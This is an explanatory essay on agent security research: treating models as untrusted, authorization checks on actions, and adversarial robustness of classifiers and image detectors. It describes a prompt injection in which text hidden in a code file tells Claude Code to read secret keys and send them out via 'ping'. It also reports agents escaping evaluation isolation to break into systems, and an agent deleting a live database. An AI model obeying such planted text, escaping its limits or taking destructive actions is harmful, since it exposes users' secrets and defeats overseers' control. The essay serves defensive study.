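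Limiting what an agent can do is the most promising measure against both adversarial attacks and distribution shift in systems that take actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program. Separate software checks each action against a policy, gives the agent only the access its task requires, and controls where sensitive information can go. All eleven attacks that the paper analyses involved a failure to control the flow of information. In one, an attacker hid text in a code file instructing Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with "ping", a network command that the product allowed without asking the user.

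These limits cover agents that pursue unauthorised goals, as well as hijacking and mistakes. The paper's example of agents escaping their limits is the 2026 incident in which agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation got around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. A defence that looked only for malicious instructions from outsiders would not have addressed this.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position by looking at how researchers test agents. One author examined all 45 attack tasks in two well-known benchmarks and imagined a legitimate reason for each requested action. For example, a transfer of $30,000 in small amounts could be theft, or it could be a customer moving a house deposit under a daily limit. Some of the reasons are strained, such as forwarding a login code to a trusted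 partner, but the paper is right that the wording of a request doesn't show whether the person had the right to make it.

Siu and colleagues propose that the system instead check who gave the command, whether the overall task is authorised, whether each action serves that task, and whether the information may go where the agent is sending it. An agent that deletes a company's live database while trying to free storage space fails the third check, even though no attacker is involved. That check could therefore stop both a sabotage attempt and an accident like the one at Replit.

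This approach also has limits. Somebody has to turn a vague request into precise permissions, and the right permissions may change as the agent works. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that security proofs normally assume there is something the attacker can't do, such as tamper with a protected component, and it is unclear what that would be for AI agents. Permissions also don't prevent wrong answers from a system that only gives answers. A sepsis model can fail to flag a patient while staying within its permissions, so hospitals still need local testing and regular checks.

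Methods from attack research can also improve reliability directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces small pixel changes with realistic variations, generated by a second model that learns how images vary naturally, and trains the classifier on the most damaging ones. The second model can be reused on new datasets, but it has to be accurate, and it won't prepare the classifier for a kind of change that was absent from the second model's training data.

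Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test for that remaining problem. Researchers would leave whole families of changes out of training, then measure how well the model copes with them. The result would help indicate how the model might handle both new attacks and unfamiliar cameras, since the developer knows neither in advance. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) combines the two problems more directly by attacking detectors of AI-generated images under realistic online sharing conditions, including the processing that social media platforms apply to uploads. The attacks were restricted to plausible edits, such as the bands around a meme. The detectors did considerably worse than laboratory tests had suggested, so a platform that tested for attacks and ordinary processing separately could overestimate its protection against fakes.
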